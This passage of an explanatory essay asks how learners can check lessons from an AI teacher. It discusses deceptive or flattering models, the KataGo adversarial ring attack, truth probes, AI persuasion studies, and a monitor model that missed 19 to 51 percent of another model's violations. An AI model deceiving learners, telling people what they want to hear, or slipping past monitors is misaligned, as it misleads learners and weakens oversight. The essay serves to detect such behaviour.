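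The blog Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with a joke. A person asks a language model for an important superintelligent insight. The model predicts what this person is most likely to believe, and delights them by answering that all problems are the fault of people they already dislike.

### Questioning a model while looking inside it

Kim and colleagues propose a way to catch a deceptive AI teacher, called "open-model surgery". Researchers would talk with a model while they disable some of its connections or strengthen some of its activations, and ask it to explain what changes. They compare this to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking. A model that gave false explanations would have to keep them consistent with what the researchers could see happening inside it. Long questioning might expose contradictions even without the surgery.

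Kim and colleagues have not tested this method on a deceptive model. It requires researchers to understand the model's internals well enough to notice a contradiction, which is hardest when the model uses a concept that people do not have. A model's explanation can also match its activations and still be wrong. KataGo's network evaluated the doomed rings as safe, so an accurate report of that evaluation would have misled the student.

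In the KataGo study, Wang and colleagues inspected the network's activations on two boards that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring on one of them. A few groups of activations in one layer responded strongly to the difference. But the researchers knew where to look because the adversary had already exposed the flaw.

Other researchers hope to find a model's knowledge without relying on its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier work that found, without labelled examples, directions in models' activations related to whether a statement is true. Such a direction might instead track what people believe, since belief and truth usually agree on questions people can check. The 2026 paper itself proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, then having it answer as if to an ideal evaluator. This might work, but Friedl and colleagues' theorem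 implies that feedback on the answers alone cannot guarantee it.

### Feeling convinced is not evidence of learning

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives learners reason to doubt that they would notice if a lesson were wrong. In three of the study's four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it in writing with a person or an AI system. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

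The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, the systems made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters. People who talked to the limited version also reported learning less, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale.

However, people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, so that feeling was no guide to whether the information was correct. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (r = 0.05). False claims were also about as strongly linked to changes of opinion as true ones. These links are correlations, and the researchers did not test what people knew afterwards, so some people may have learned a good deal.

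Most of the persuasion also wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A strong change of mind just after a conversation is therefore a poor guide to what will last. The drop does not measure forgetting, because a person can remember a fact and still return to an old opinion.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the debaters could learn from the machine that beat them. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised with it, read its instructions, saw how far each of their own earlier conversations had shifted someone's opinion, and looked up what the machine would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 percent more checkable claims, which was the machine's most visible habit, but their effect on opinions rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. Much of the machine's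 advantage came from writing nearly 300 words in under a second, and people can't be taught to do that, just as they can't be taught to search as deeply as a chess engine.

### What a learner can check now

The best check is to use the lesson somewhere its author can't control the result. In the 1840s, astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there must be another planet, and calculated its position. In 1846 Johann Galle used a telescope to find Neptune about one degree from the predicted place. Friedl and colleagues use the case to show how a hidden fact can become observable. Someone who could not follow the calculation could still check the prediction by looking through the telescope. However, a successful prediction does not confirm every step of the reasoning behind it, and many lessons make no prediction that anyone can test soon.

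In games and other tasks with a clear result, a learner can also try to make the lesson fail. Ordinary use may never expose a weakness. KataGo had one that ordinary play missed in its first years, but a program trained to look for weaknesses found it with about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Few learners have that much computing power, but they can try strange positions and extreme cases by hand. Even if they find no failure, one may still exist. For a mathematical claim, Lean can rule out such failures, but only in the formal proof.

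A learner can test an explanation by changing only the feature it names and running the machine again. If the explanation for a good move is that a pawn is on h6, the machine's evaluation of the move should change when the pawn is on h7 instead. If it doesn't, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete. The test works only if the learner can recognise the feature and change it separately. It also checks the explanation only against the machine's evaluation, so it would not reveal a mistake in that evaluation.

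A second machine can catch some errors, but it may share the first one's weaknesses. The ring attack worked on several Go programs from different developers. According to Exame, the UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51 percent when it also read the full chain of thought. The number of records and the reason for the difference are unknown, and in other studies the chain of thought helped monitors. A learner who asks another model for a second opinion should therefore first show it the problem and the answer without the explanation.

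If none of these checks is possible, a learner can question the teacher about things that people already know. Wrong answers would be a good reason to distrust the rest of the lesson, but right answers are less reassuring because a human simulator would give them too.
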